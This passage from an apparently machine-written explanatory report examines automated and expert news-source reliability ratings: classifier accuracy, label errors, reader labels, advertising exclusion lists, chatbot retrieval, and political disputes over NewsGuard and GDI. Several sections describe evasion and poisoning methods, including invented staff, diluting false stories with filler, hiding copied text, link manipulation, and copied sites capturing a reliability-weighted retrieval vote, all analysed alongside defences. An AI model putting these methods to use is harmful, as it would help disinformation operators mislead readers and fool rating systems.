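If half of the sites were unreliable, 85% of the same program's flags would be correct. Accuracy in a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to performance on the open web. Eldifrawi and colleagues used such a test, so their 88% accuracy does not mean that 88% of flags would be right in practice.

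Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a program to recognise disinformation sites from 33 technical features, such as the company that registered the web address. They collected about 550 sites each of disinformation, genuine news and other material. The program reached an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen disinformation site above a randomly chosen site of another kind 95% of the time.

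They then ran the program for five days on live feeds of new web addresses and social media links, and it classified 1,326,151 sites. The researchers checked 100 sites from Twitter that it had labelled as disinformation and found that only 5 were. They still considered this good enough for practical use, because a person can discard false alarms quickly, and the trial uncovered two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. But a platform that automatically blocked every flagged site would have blocked 19 other sites for each disinformation site.

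Rarity may explain only part of the drop. The program may also have partly learned to recognise dead sites, because only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the training collection were still active, while all of the news sites were.

### Errors inherited from the labels

A program that learns from expert ratings also learns the experts' mistakes, and testing it against the same ratings does not reveal them. If experts label 1,000 outlets as reliable or unreliable and get 100 wrong, a program that copies every label classifies only 900 outlets correctly, but its measured accuracy is 100%.

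Now suppose a better program classifies 95% of the outlets correctly, including 95% of those the experts got wrong. It agrees with the experts on 855 of their 900 correct labels and 5 of their 100 incorrect ones, so its measured accuracy is 86%. A developer who chose between the two programs by their test results would pick the worse one.

Gaps in coverage cause similar problems. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, found several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India among the most shared sites that NewsGuard had not rated. A program trained on NewsGuard's ratings would have few examples of good journalism from these countries, and testing it on outlets from the same ratings would not reveal this weakness.

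Comparing two raters helps only with outlets both have rated. According to *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had rated only about 20% of the 8,178 sites with publicised NewsGuard ratings.

A program can also learn from what fact-checkers chose to check. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) examined a collection of articles from fact-checking websites, one of which specialised in celebrity gossip. A simple program that looked only at the words in headlines was right 78% of the time. Its strongest signals of unreliability were mostly celebrities' names, such as "brad" and "pitt". A much more powerful language model that read the whole article was right only 81% of the time.

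Zhou and colleagues found a more serious flaw in a collection that gave every article the label of its publisher. A language model called RoBERTa classified 97% of articles correctly when the training and test articles came from the same sites. Accuracy fell to 80% when the test articles came from new sites. The researchers then labelled the sites at random, so the labels no longer indicated reliability, and the model still scored 95% in the first kind of test because it had learned to recognise the sites.

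The 80% is an average over five ways of dividing up the sites, and the individual results ranged from below 60% to above 90%. Sites that resembled those in the training data were easier to classify, so Zhou and colleagues expect results for newly created unreliable sites to be towards the lower end. The systems for rating whole outlets described in earlier sections mostly avoid this flaw because their developers tested them on outlets left out of training, but errors in the labels can still affect them.

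### Invented staff and borrowed text

An operator who loses readers or advertising because of a bad score has a reason to disguise the site. The easiest criteria to fake are those a site can meet by publishing information about itself. A language model can write an ethics code, a corrections policy and biographies of invented reporters. NewsGuard gives a site 10 of its 100 points for naming its writers and leadership. Raters can look for outside evidence, such as a reporter's earlier work or a company record, but this is slow, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often they detect invented staff.

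Operators can also dilute false stories with accurate ones. Suppose a site has 20 misleading articles and 20 factual ones. If its owner adds 360 reworded news agency reports, the proportion of misleading articles falls from 50% to 5%, and a score based on that proportion rises. Raters could counter this by giving more weight to the articles that people share, as the Global Disinformation Index did in half of its American sample, since getting people to share filler is harder than publishing it.

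In *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) simulated copying within individual articles. They used more than 158,000 articles from 48 outlets that covered American politics in 2018, and trained a program to tell mainstream articles from unreliable ones by features such as writing style. They then added sentences from mainstream reports to the unreliable articles. In the most extreme version, the copied text was one and a half times as long as the original article. A real site could hide this text from readers while leaving it visible to software.

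The program became less accurate as the amount of copying and the number of sites involved increased. When the researchers retrained it every week on the latest eight weeks of articles, its accuracy recovered within weeks. They suggest that the program learned to rely more on features that copying does not remove, such as highly emotional writing.

This defence has two limits. Every retraining used labels that already identified the attacking sites as unreliable, and a new site has no such label. The simulated attackers also left their own sentences unchanged. Horne and colleagues expected that a site changing its style completely would have to hire editors or develop its own software, and would lose readers because calmer writing attracts fewer of them. Language models have largely removed the need for editors or custom software, but the site would still lose readers.

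Horne and colleagues also simulated unreliable sites that publish sound articles for up to eight weeks so that the program learns from misleading examples. This attack is meant to make the program reject mainstream news, but it mostly made the program accept the attackers' articles, which were harmless during that period. Accuracy recovered almost immediately afterwards. Unreliable sites did more damage by blocking the program from downloading their articles. Even when only the most productive of them did so, the program's performance fell sharply once it had discarded its older examples. Keeping examples for longer or adding replacement sites could reduce the damage.

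Another defence relies on unreliable sites' habit of copying articles from one another. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) proposed rating sites by these copying patterns, arguing that operators could avoid detection only by writing original falsehoods, which is expensive. That premise is now out of date. The operators of DC Weekly, the Russian influence site, stopped copying articles word for word once they had a language model to reword them. A search for identical text would have missed the link between the reworded articles and their sources, but a search for matching quotations and pictures might still have found it.

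### Cloned outlets and fresh addresses

Instead of building a reputation, an operator can imitate an established outlet. In experiments with newspaper pages, Liao and Cao found that changing the logo while the outlet's name was hidden moved a model's credibility judgement across a range of 7.1 log-odds, compared with 10.9 for changing the name. They did not test cloned websites, but a clone that copied a respected newspaper's logo would probably benefit.

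Looking up ratings by exact web address is a simple defence against cloned sites, because a clone has a different address and therefore no rating. This defence fails when a false story circulates without an address, as with the video that impersonated Le Point.

A site with a bad rating can also move to a new address. Hounsel and colleagues hoped to catch such sites early, because many of their technical features are available as soon as somebody registers an address. Disinformation sites in their data tended to use cheap registration and hosting companies aimed at consumers. An honest newsroom starting with little money may well use the same companies, so these features are better for choosing sites for human review than for blocking them.

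Some features, such as the site's visual theme, are easy to change. Others require money or planning, such as a more expensive hosting company or an older address. Removing words like "herald" from the address would hide one of the strongest signals, but could also make the site less convincing. Hounsel and colleagues argued that these obstacles would make evasion difficult, but did not test this against anyone trying to evade. The obstacles may deter the owner of a $100 content farm, but they are trivial for a state.

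A site's age is a particularly weak signal. Hounsel and colleagues describe the lifespan of a site's registration as one of their most predictive features, but they rank it 22nd out of 33. In Loth and colleagues' list of problematic sites, the median age of an address was 14 years, so distrusting young sites would miss most of them.

### Manipulating links

Groups of sites can raise their position in some rankings by linking to one another. This does not work under the backward-looking formula of Burdisso and colleagues if no labelled outlet links to the group, directly or through other sites, because every site in it keeps a score of zero. But the formula's yes/no test counts any score above zero as reliable, so a single link from a known reliable outlet is enough unless links from unreliable outlets outweigh it. An operator might get such a link by buying an old site that newspapers still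 link to.

The investment method is easier to manipulate because it raises an outlet's score for linking to the same sites as reliable outlets. A content farm could add such links to thousands of articles at almost no cost.

Links can also be used to damage an honest outlet. If one known reliable outlet, with a score of +1, sends 30% of its links to an unrated newspaper, the backward-looking formula with a discount factor of 0.4 gives the newspaper a score of:

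0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12

Now ten sites that experts have labelled unreliable, each with a score of −1, start sending the newspaper 20% of their links:

0.4 × (0.30 − 10 × 0.20) = 0.4 × (−1.70) = −0.68

The newspaper has changed nothing and can't stop other sites from linking to it, but it now counts as unreliable. Even one known unreliable site could push its score below zero by sending it more than 30% of its links. The attackers risk little, since their own sites are already labelled unreliable.

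Burdisso and colleagues tested a variant that would prevent this, although they did not design it as a defence. It counts incoming links only from reliable outlets and outgoing links only to unreliable ones, so the newspaper would keep its 0.12 as long as it did not link to unreliable sites itself. However, in the test that included outlets of mixed quality, macro F1 fell from 75 to 56. The variant would also penalise a newspaper that linked to a false story to correct it.

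A better threshold might recover most of the lost accuracy. When the researchers withheld the outlets' own labels, the variant ranked outlets about as well as the original formula did. Its correlation with NewsGuard's scores was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the original. Burdisso and colleagues explain that the variant's two parts are on different scales, so zero is a poor dividing line between reliable and unreliable outlets. They did not test a different threshold or the effect of deliberate manipulation.

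### Misleading stories from reputable outlets

Even an accurate source score can't show whether a particular story is misleading. This matters most for reputable outlets, because so many people read them.

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. The links had circulated widely on Facebook during the first three months of the vaccine rollout in 2021. In experiments with a total of 18,725 people, the researchers measured how headlines from 130 stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of the other headlines, then combined each effect with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

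According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the Facebook links studied received 2.7 billion views. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted for 0.3% of these views, and stories from sites with low credibility ratings for 5.1%. A flagged story did more harm each time someone saw it, but unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, says the unflagged stories reduced vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, and the flagged ones by 0.05.

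The most viewed link was an article from a well-regarded mainstream outlet about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. Its headline implied that the vaccine was responsible, although the article said the cause of death was uncertain. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

The factor of 46 does not directly measure what source rating would miss, because some of the unflagged stories came from sites with low ratings. Blocking all those sites would have removed 5.1% of the views, and probably a larger share of the harm if their stories were more persuasive than average. The estimates of harm are also uncertain because they rely on people's stated intentions and, for most headlines, on predictions. The researchers' exploratory estimate that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the sceptical content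 is even less certain. The view counts are much more certain, since they come from Facebook's own data.

Raters do consider headlines, but an outlet with a pattern of deceptive ones loses only 10 of NewsGuard's 100 points, and an outlet with a single bad headline may lose none. Allen recommends that platforms prioritise reviewing posts from the people and organisations with the most followers, whatever their reputation. Fact-checkers could then have checked the story about the doctor early, while a filter based on source scores would have let it through.

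## What scores change for readers, platforms, advertisers and AI systems

Readers can see a news site's reliability score beside a link, social networks and search engines can rank by it, advertisers can refuse to buy space on low-scoring sites, and chatbots can leave those sites out of their answers.

### Labels in the browser

The best test of labels in everyday use is a field experiment with NewsGuard's browser extension, which Aslett, Guess and colleagues ran in the United States in the summer of 2020 and reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022). The extension puts a small shield beside links in search results and social media feeds, green for sites that score 60 or more and red for those below. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to install it and compared them with the other participants after three to four weeks. Both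 surveys were completed by 3,337 people, 968 of whom let the researchers see which websites they visited.

On average, the shields had no measurable effect on how much unreliable news people read, how much they trusted the media, or how likely they were to believe false statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Poor compliance doesn't explain this, because 80% of the people given the extension still had it running in the final week.

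Most participants had little unreliable news to give up. More than 65% had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the average score of the news they read was 87.6 out of 100. They may also have seen few shields, since the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The researchers could not record which labels appeared on participants' screens.

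The shields may have helped the tenth of participants whose news had the lowest scores. The average score of what they read rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July, when the free version stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues think people may have gradually learned which sites to avoid. But this group included fewer than 100 of the 968 participants, and the researchers looked at it only after the main analysis had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely. They call the finding suggestive, and it needs to be tested again with more people who read a lot of unreliable news.

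### Experiments on sharing

Ratings work better in experiments on what people would share. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) showed 1,627 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false, laid out like Facebook posts. Some participants saw half of the headlines with a rating of the source from one to five stars. Ratings from eight fact-checkers lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ratings from 970 laypeople lowered it by 0.042. Willingness to share true headlines did not change significantly.

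In the group that saw the fact-checkers' stars, willingness also fell by 0.064 for false headlines without a rating. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from reminding people that sources differ in reliability, and less from a particular site's rating.

*Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* describes a simulated social network with 415 participants, in which every account had a credibility score. People liked and shared fewer false posts when the scores were visible, and believed fewer false claims afterwards. But their own scores fell when they shared false posts, so they may have been protecting their reputations rather than judging other accounts.

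These results are compatible with the field experiment because the two studies differed so much in how much unreliable news people saw. Suppose a label makes people skip one in five of the unreliable articles they would otherwise have read. For someone who gets 2% of their news from unreliable sites, the share drops to about 1.6%, a change that is almost impossible to detect. For someone who gets 40% from such sites, it drops to about 35%. Half the headlines Celadin and colleagues showed each participant were false, so even a modest effect was easy to detect.

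Sharing may also be easier to influence than reading. People often share without much thought, and sharing a falsehood can embarrass them publicly, while nobody sees what they read. But Celadin and colleagues asked people what they would do, and showed them prominent stars that the instructions had explained. A small shield in a busy feed would probably have less effect.

### When the verdict comes from a machine

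Automated ratings will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong label can do more harm than no label. The clearest evidence comes from fact-checks of single headlines rather than ratings of sources. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks written by people.

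ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true ones, confirming 3, calling 4 false and expressing uncertainty about 13. The researchers measured how well people told the headlines apart:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised people's discernment between true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, mostly because people believed more of the true ones. ChatGPT's verdicts did not improve discernment. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, although this figure is based on only two headlines.

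ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models, but people's reactions to a wrong verdict are less likely to have changed. If a rating service wrongly gives an honest newspaper a red label, some readers will probably stop believing the newspaper. A careful service would mark new sites "unknown", which some readers may take as mild approval, so services should test the wording before they use it.

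### Ranking by source quality

When a platform ranks posts by source quality, the scores affect what readers see even if they never notice a label. Suppose a social network estimates a user's interest at 0.9 for a post from a site scoring 40 and at 0.6 for a post from a site scoring 90. The first post ranks higher on interest alone. If the network multiplies interest by the site's score as a fraction of 100, the posts get 0.36 and 0.54, and the second post ranks higher.

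In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would survey users about which news sources they knew and trusted, and favour the trusted ones in its feed. After the November 2020 American election, it temporarily gave more weight to its own quality scores for publishers. It is unclear how much either step changed what people believed.

Surveys of ordinary users can at least distinguish mainstream outlets from hyperpartisan and false-news sites. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked two groups of 1,010 and 970 people how much they trusted 60 sources. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, every mainstream outlet except one was trusted more than every hyperpartisan or false-news site. The method is less suitable for new outlets, because people tend to distrust names they don't recognise. For this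 reason, Celadin and colleagues suggest showing little-known sources without a rating.

Ranking probably matters most in search, where people tend to click on the top results. But people who search online to check a false article can become more likely to believe it, according to *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. If poor results are part of the cause, moving reliable sources up the page should help, as long as a reliable source has covered the subject. Search engines still have room to improve, since they did worse than chatbots in NPR's test of foreign propaganda (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

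Ranking has two drawbacks that labels do not. A publisher may never find out that a platform has moved its articles down, and so have no chance to dispute it, as it could with a red shield. Readers cannot easily find a post that the platform has moved far down, whereas they can ignore a label they disagree with.

### Advertising and exclusion lists

Advertisers use scores to decide which sites to avoid. When someone opens a web page, software often auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second. An advertiser with an exclusion list does not bid for space on the listed sites. NewsGuard says brands use its data to advertise on reliable news sources while avoiding risk to their reputation.

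Exclusion lists can reduce a site's advertising income by removing bidders. Suppose three companies bid $4, $3 and $1 for a thousand views, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. If the first two adopt a list that includes the site, its income falls from $4 to $1 per thousand views. The loss depends on which bidders use the list, so the site would lose nothing if only the $3 bidder used it.

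A cut of this size would hurt a newspaper much more than a content farm. A site that cost $100 to build recovers that money after 25,000 views at $4 per thousand views, or after 100,000 views at $1, so it could still make a profit. A local newspaper whose advertising income fell from $400,000 to $100,000 would probably have to lay off reporters. A low score may therefore not be enough to close a content farm, but it can seriously damage an honest outlet that receives one by mistake.

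An exclusion list also misses every site that nobody has rated yet. Advertisers can avoid this problem with an inclusion list, which allows advertisements only on approved sites, but honest new outlets then earn nothing until somebody rates them. Advertisements from large companies still reach content farms. For example, Expedia and AT&T advertisements appeared beside the invented Super Bowl story. That case shows that the controls can fail, but not how much advertising money reaches such sites. A US government order also restricts how some advertising agencies may use exclusion lists.

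### Giving a chatbot information about its sources

Chatbot users can now see scores too, through a NewsGuard tool that displays its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the tool showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100. The rating is still a label for the reader, added after the chatbot has written its answer.

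A developer can instead give the model information about the source before it answers. Schlichtkrull tested this with the machine-written background reports on outlets described earlier. GPT-4 used a single web page to answer each question on a disputed subject, once with a report on the page's publisher and once without. Eleven researchers in related fields compared 20 pairs of answers each. They preferred the answer written with the report in 165 of 220 comparisons, and the one without it in 26. They also rated how misleading the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.57 with the report and 2.58 without it. The reports helped even though they were incomplete, but the test was small and the judges were not typical users.

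### Retrieval weighted by reliability

Developers can also build source reliability into retrieval. Ordinary retrieval picks the documents that best match the question, whoever published them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose having the language model write a separate answer from each source's documents, or "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The program then groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the reliability weights of the sources behind each group, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

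The weights come from comparing the sources with one another on a set of test questions, so no human has to rate them:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. The program picks the winning answer to each test question by weighted vote.
3. It calculates each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring "I don't know".
4. It gives each source a new weight and returns to step 2, until the weights stop changing.

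With N sources, the new weight is:

weight = N × reliability − 1

One of the paper's examples asks when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Of six sources, three have no answer, two give November 2018 and one gives November 2017, which is correct. A simple majority vote gives 2018. The estimated reliabilities are 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the right one. With N = 6, the wrong answer scores 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and the right one scores 4.34.

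Hwang and colleagues report that their method consistently beat ordinary retrieval and simple majority voting, and that its advantage grew with the number of sources. With 1,000 sources, consulting only the four most reliable ones with relevant information reduced the text the model had to process by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768.

Most of these tests used simulated sources, which the researchers built from true and false documents in known proportions. They also tried the reliability estimate on real statements by two politicians and an account on X, using Google News to check them. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with true shares of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. These results are encouraging, but they cover only three sources, none of them a news outlet.

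The method has a serious weakness if unreliable sites copy one another. Suppose five of nine sites give the same false answers to every test question and the other four give the correct ones. The five win every vote in the first round, so each gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 8. The other four each get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, and further rounds change nothing. The Pravda network's copied articles could produce this situation. Two sensible defences would be to start with expert ratings instead of equal weights and to count sites that share material as one source.

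### Fact-checking with curated context

The strongest version of this approach lets the model use only material that people have selected. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or an option for insufficient information.

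Standard models did poorly when judging claims from memory, with macro F1 between about 0.1 and 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning added 0.06 on average where it helped, but lowered one Gemini model's score by 0.03. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Gemini models did worse with search than without it. Giving every model summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim raised macro F1 by an average of 233%, for example from 0.25 to 0.83. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with these summaries.

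DeVerna and colleagues' test is too easy to support their conclusion that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, rather than by how they reason about it. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and when a model saw six summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. A model could get nearly everything right by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. Removing the verdicts would have shown whether the models could also judge the evidence.

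The result is still useful for claims that somebody has already checked, because false stories often come back and a chatbot that finds the old fact-check can answer correctly. It is weak evidence of how well chatbots handle new stories. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may need less help.

### NewsGuard's own chatbot

In June 2026, NewsGuard launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers only from sources that score at least 60 and do not promote provably false claims. It also excludes sites that NewsGuard considers to be run by hostile foreign powers. According to NewsGuard (2026), about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated qualify. The chatbot also checks its answers against a catalogue of 64,000 examples of false claims. In September it became available in France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

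The design should prevent the most obvious failures, such as citing a Pravda site, but a rated newspaper can still be wrong, and the language model can still misread a correct article. NewsGuard promises that no hoax from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks will get into the answers, but no independent test of the chatbot appears to exist. Such a test could reasonably start from NewsGuard's audits of its competitors, if somebody else picked the claims and scored the answers.

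The chatbot also ties publishers' income to their scores. A subscription costs $6 a month in the United States, and NewsGuard shares the revenue equally with the publishers it cites. In *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*, Stelter reports that payments depend on how often the chatbot cites an outlet, and that only two of the outlets NewsGuard informed in advance asked to opt out. An outlet with 60 points can be paid, while one with 57.5 earns nothing. This gives publishers a good reason to correct errors and name their owners, but also a stronger reason to fake whatever raises their score. NewsGuard also now rates outlets that help it sell subscriptions.

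### What disappears with unrated outlets

A chatbot that uses only approved sources excludes unrated outlets along with proven sources of falsehoods. This affects few widely read outlets, because NewsGuard has rated nearly all of them. But an unrated outlet may be the only one covering a particular town, language or specialist subject.

Suppose a newsroom opens in a county that has lost its newspaper and reports that the mayor took a bribe. Nobody has rated the site yet. A resident who asks NewsGuard AI about the story could get no answer, or one based on the official version, because the chatbot's approved sources include local government websites. The resident would then miss the most important report, even if every source the chatbot used met the criteria.

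Hwang and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much accuracy a program loses by consulting reliable sources that have nothing relevant to say. With 1,000 simulated sources, a program that consulted the four most reliable answered correctly 69% of the time. This rose to 77% when it skipped sources without relevant documents and moved on to the next most reliable.

Leaving an outlet out of chatbot answers can also keep it small, because it gains fewer readers and less income, and raters who start with the most popular outlets have less reason to look at it. This effect is probably still modest. Stelter cites a Reuters Institute survey in which about 10% of people used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 9% of American adults got news from them at least sometimes. Only 24% of Americans who get news this way said it was easy to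 tell what was true, so probably few would notice a missing source.

A chatbot could include unrated outlets without treating them as reliable. It could report that a new local site has accused the mayor, add that nobody has rated the site and no other source has confirmed the story, and link to the original. If a claim matches known propaganda, leaving the site out would be safer. The service would have to store "unrated" separately from "unreliable", and the model would have to keep the distinction in its answer, which the models in Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests often failed to do.

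## Political bias in ratings and political pressure on raters

Source ratings now help determine which outlets earn advertising income and appear in chatbots' answers, so people have reason to try to control them. A rater, or a government that pays one, could use ratings to hurt political opponents. A government could also punish raters whose scores it dislikes, or decide for itself which media are reliable. Since 2023, Americans have alleged in court both that ratings were used against political opponents and that the government interfered with the rating of media.

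### The conservative case against NewsGuard and GDI

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Media Research Center, a conservative group, has published studies arguing that NewsGuard tends to rate liberal outlets higher than conservative ones. Critics also point to NewsGuard's leadership. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* (June 2026), the Washington Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 who gave to Republicans. In 2020 Steven Brill, a co-founder of NewsGuard, suggested that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax.

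The Free Beacon's main evidence is a comparison with Chinese state media. The first two columns below give its figures. The third follows from NewsGuard's points system. Only the criteria on false content (22 points) and responsible reporting (18 points) have point values that are not multiples of 2.5, so readers can tell from an outlet's total whether it passed them.

| Outlet | Score | Passed on false content |
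|---|---|---|
| Washington Free Beacon | 80 | Yes |
| Daily Wire | 49.5 | Yes |
| China Daily | 44.5 | Yes |
| China Global Television Network | 44.5 | Yes |
| One America News Network | 22.5 | No |
| Newsmax | 20 | No |
| The Federalist | 17.5 | No |

Nearly all of the gap between China Daily and Newsmax comes from one yes-or-no judgement about false content. If China Daily had failed that test, it would have 22.5 points, the same as One America News.

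NewsGuard's explanation for that judgement exposes a flaw in the method. Matt Skibinski, its chief operating officer, told the Washington Free Beacon that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that China's control of information could prevent people from disproving some false claims. A government that hides evidence can therefore raise its own newspapers' scores, while an American outlet loses points because other journalists are free to prove it wrong. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, thinks NewsGuard should not rate Chinese outlets at all.

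The criterion also relies heavily on the analyst's judgement. An outlet fails if NewsGuard judges that it publishes false content often enough to risk significantly misleading visitors on important topics. One item NewsGuard held against Newsmax was an interview about the death of Renée Good in Minneapolis, in which a public safety consultant concluded from video that she had been accelerating towards an immigration officer. Analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* contradicted him. Conservatives can reasonably object to a rater that treats two newspapers' reading of a disputed video as proof that a guest on another channel was wrong. However, the interview was only one of several items NewsGuard held against Newsmax.

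NewsGuard also makes mistakes. On its page about the Free Beacon, it accused the site of making a false claim about voter registration software. The reporter who wrote the story produced web pages that supported it, and NewsGuard removed the passage without admitting an error. The score didn't change, and the Free Beacon still loses 12.5 points for advancing conservative views without disclosing its perspective. That criterion is fair only if NewsGuard applies it as strictly to outlets with an undisclosed liberal perspective, and a reader can't check this from one outlet's page.

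As a rated outlet, the Free Beacon has an interest in the matter, but the scores are NewsGuard's own and Skibinski did not dispute them.

The complaint against the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) is in some ways stronger. Its 2022 American study listed the *New York Post*, RealClearPolitics and the libertarian magazine *Reason* among the ten riskiest outlets, and HuffPost and BuzzFeed News among the ten least risky. All ten of the riskiest outlets were conservative or libertarian, or had readers who leaned that way. An accurate newspaper could score badly just for not publishing its internal rules. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that GDI also licenses a list of high-risk sites to paying clients under private agreements. A publisher may lose income because of such a list without knowing that it is on it.

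### The raters' replies

NewsGuard counters that Fox News scores 20 points higher than its liberal rival MSNBC. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the firm adds that the conservative Washington Examiner outscores the liberal Daily Beast, and that the Daily Caller outscores Daily Kos. It also says that within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another of bias towards them.

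These examples show that NewsGuard doesn't mark down every conservative outlet, but they can't exclude a smaller bias, because NewsGuard chose the pairs, just as the Free Beacon chose China Daily and Newsmax. Criticism from both sides isn't evidence of balance either, since one side may be right.

The reply on Chinese media is better. Both Chinese outlets score below 60, so NewsGuard classes them as unreliable. On its China Daily page, it warns that the site generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy. A developer who excluded every source below 60 would exclude both China Daily and Newsmax. The odd ranking matters only to someone who uses the exact scores, for example to weight sources in a chatbot's answers.

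The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Brill says he has given no money to politicians. His co-founder, Gordon Crovitz, was publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*. Donations by executives and advisers are weak evidence of whether ratings are biased. It would be much better to have analysts with different politics rate the same articles without knowing who published them.

The Free Beacon is more worried that NewsGuard's judgements will enter AI models as supposedly neutral training data. Skibinski says that AI companies do not license the ratings of American news sites and have bought only a product about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train on NewsGuard data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not answer. The risk is plausible because NewsGuard would gladly sell AI companies its full set of ratings, but nobody has shown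 that its judgements have entered models this way.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Lower average scores for conservative outlets would not prove bias if those outlets were less accurate. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues examined a closely related question about account suspensions. They followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 American election, half of whom had shared a hashtag for Donald Trump and half one for Joe Biden. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended the Trump supporters 4.4 times as often as the Biden supporters.

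The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. To test whether this result reflected liberal bias among the fact-checkers who had rated the sites, the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties, and then from Republicans alone. The difference remained. They found a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

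A rule with no political criteria can still lead a platform to suspend more conservatives than liberals. For example, a platform might suspend every account that posts more than ten links a month to sites that a balanced panel distrusts. If 200 of 1,000 conservative users and 50 of 1,000 liberal users post that many, the platform will suspend four times as many conservatives as liberals.

The study establishes that unequal results are not enough to prove a rule is biased. It does not show that any particular rule was neutral. The researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended each account, and the Trump supporters' accounts were also more likely to be bots. More importantly for source rating, the study is about people who share news, so it could be entirely correct even if NewsGuard or GDI rated an honest conservative newspaper ten points too low.

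To prove political bias in ratings, a critic would have to find equally accurate outlets that get different scores. The same goes for the liberal tilt in language models' ratings.

### Government money for raters

The US Constitution restricts what governments do about speech, but it does not require private companies to be unbiased. Much of the conservative case in court is therefore about whether the government backed the raters.

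In December 2023 the Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued the US State Department. They alleged that its Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign propaganda, had funded and promoted NewsGuard and GDI, whose ratings reduced American outlets' readership and advertising. In May 2024 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it had occurred, so the decision did not establish that the funding had harmed anyone.

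Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low ratings, sued NewsGuard and the United States in 2023. NewsGuard had received a $750,000 Pentagon contract in 2021, according to the Free Beacon. A New York judge dismissed the suit in March 2025. Reason reports that she held the ratings to be expressions of opinion and found that the site had not plausibly alleged they were false. She also found that, even if NewsGuard counted as an arm of the state, Consortium News had not adequately alleged a violation of free speech.

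The ruling protects ratings as opinion but does not certify that they are right. That protection is slightly awkward for NewsGuard, which sells its scores as the result of factual checks against published criteria. A score can be both opinion and the result of factual checks, because an analyst who has established the facts may still need judgement to decide that they make a site unreliable.
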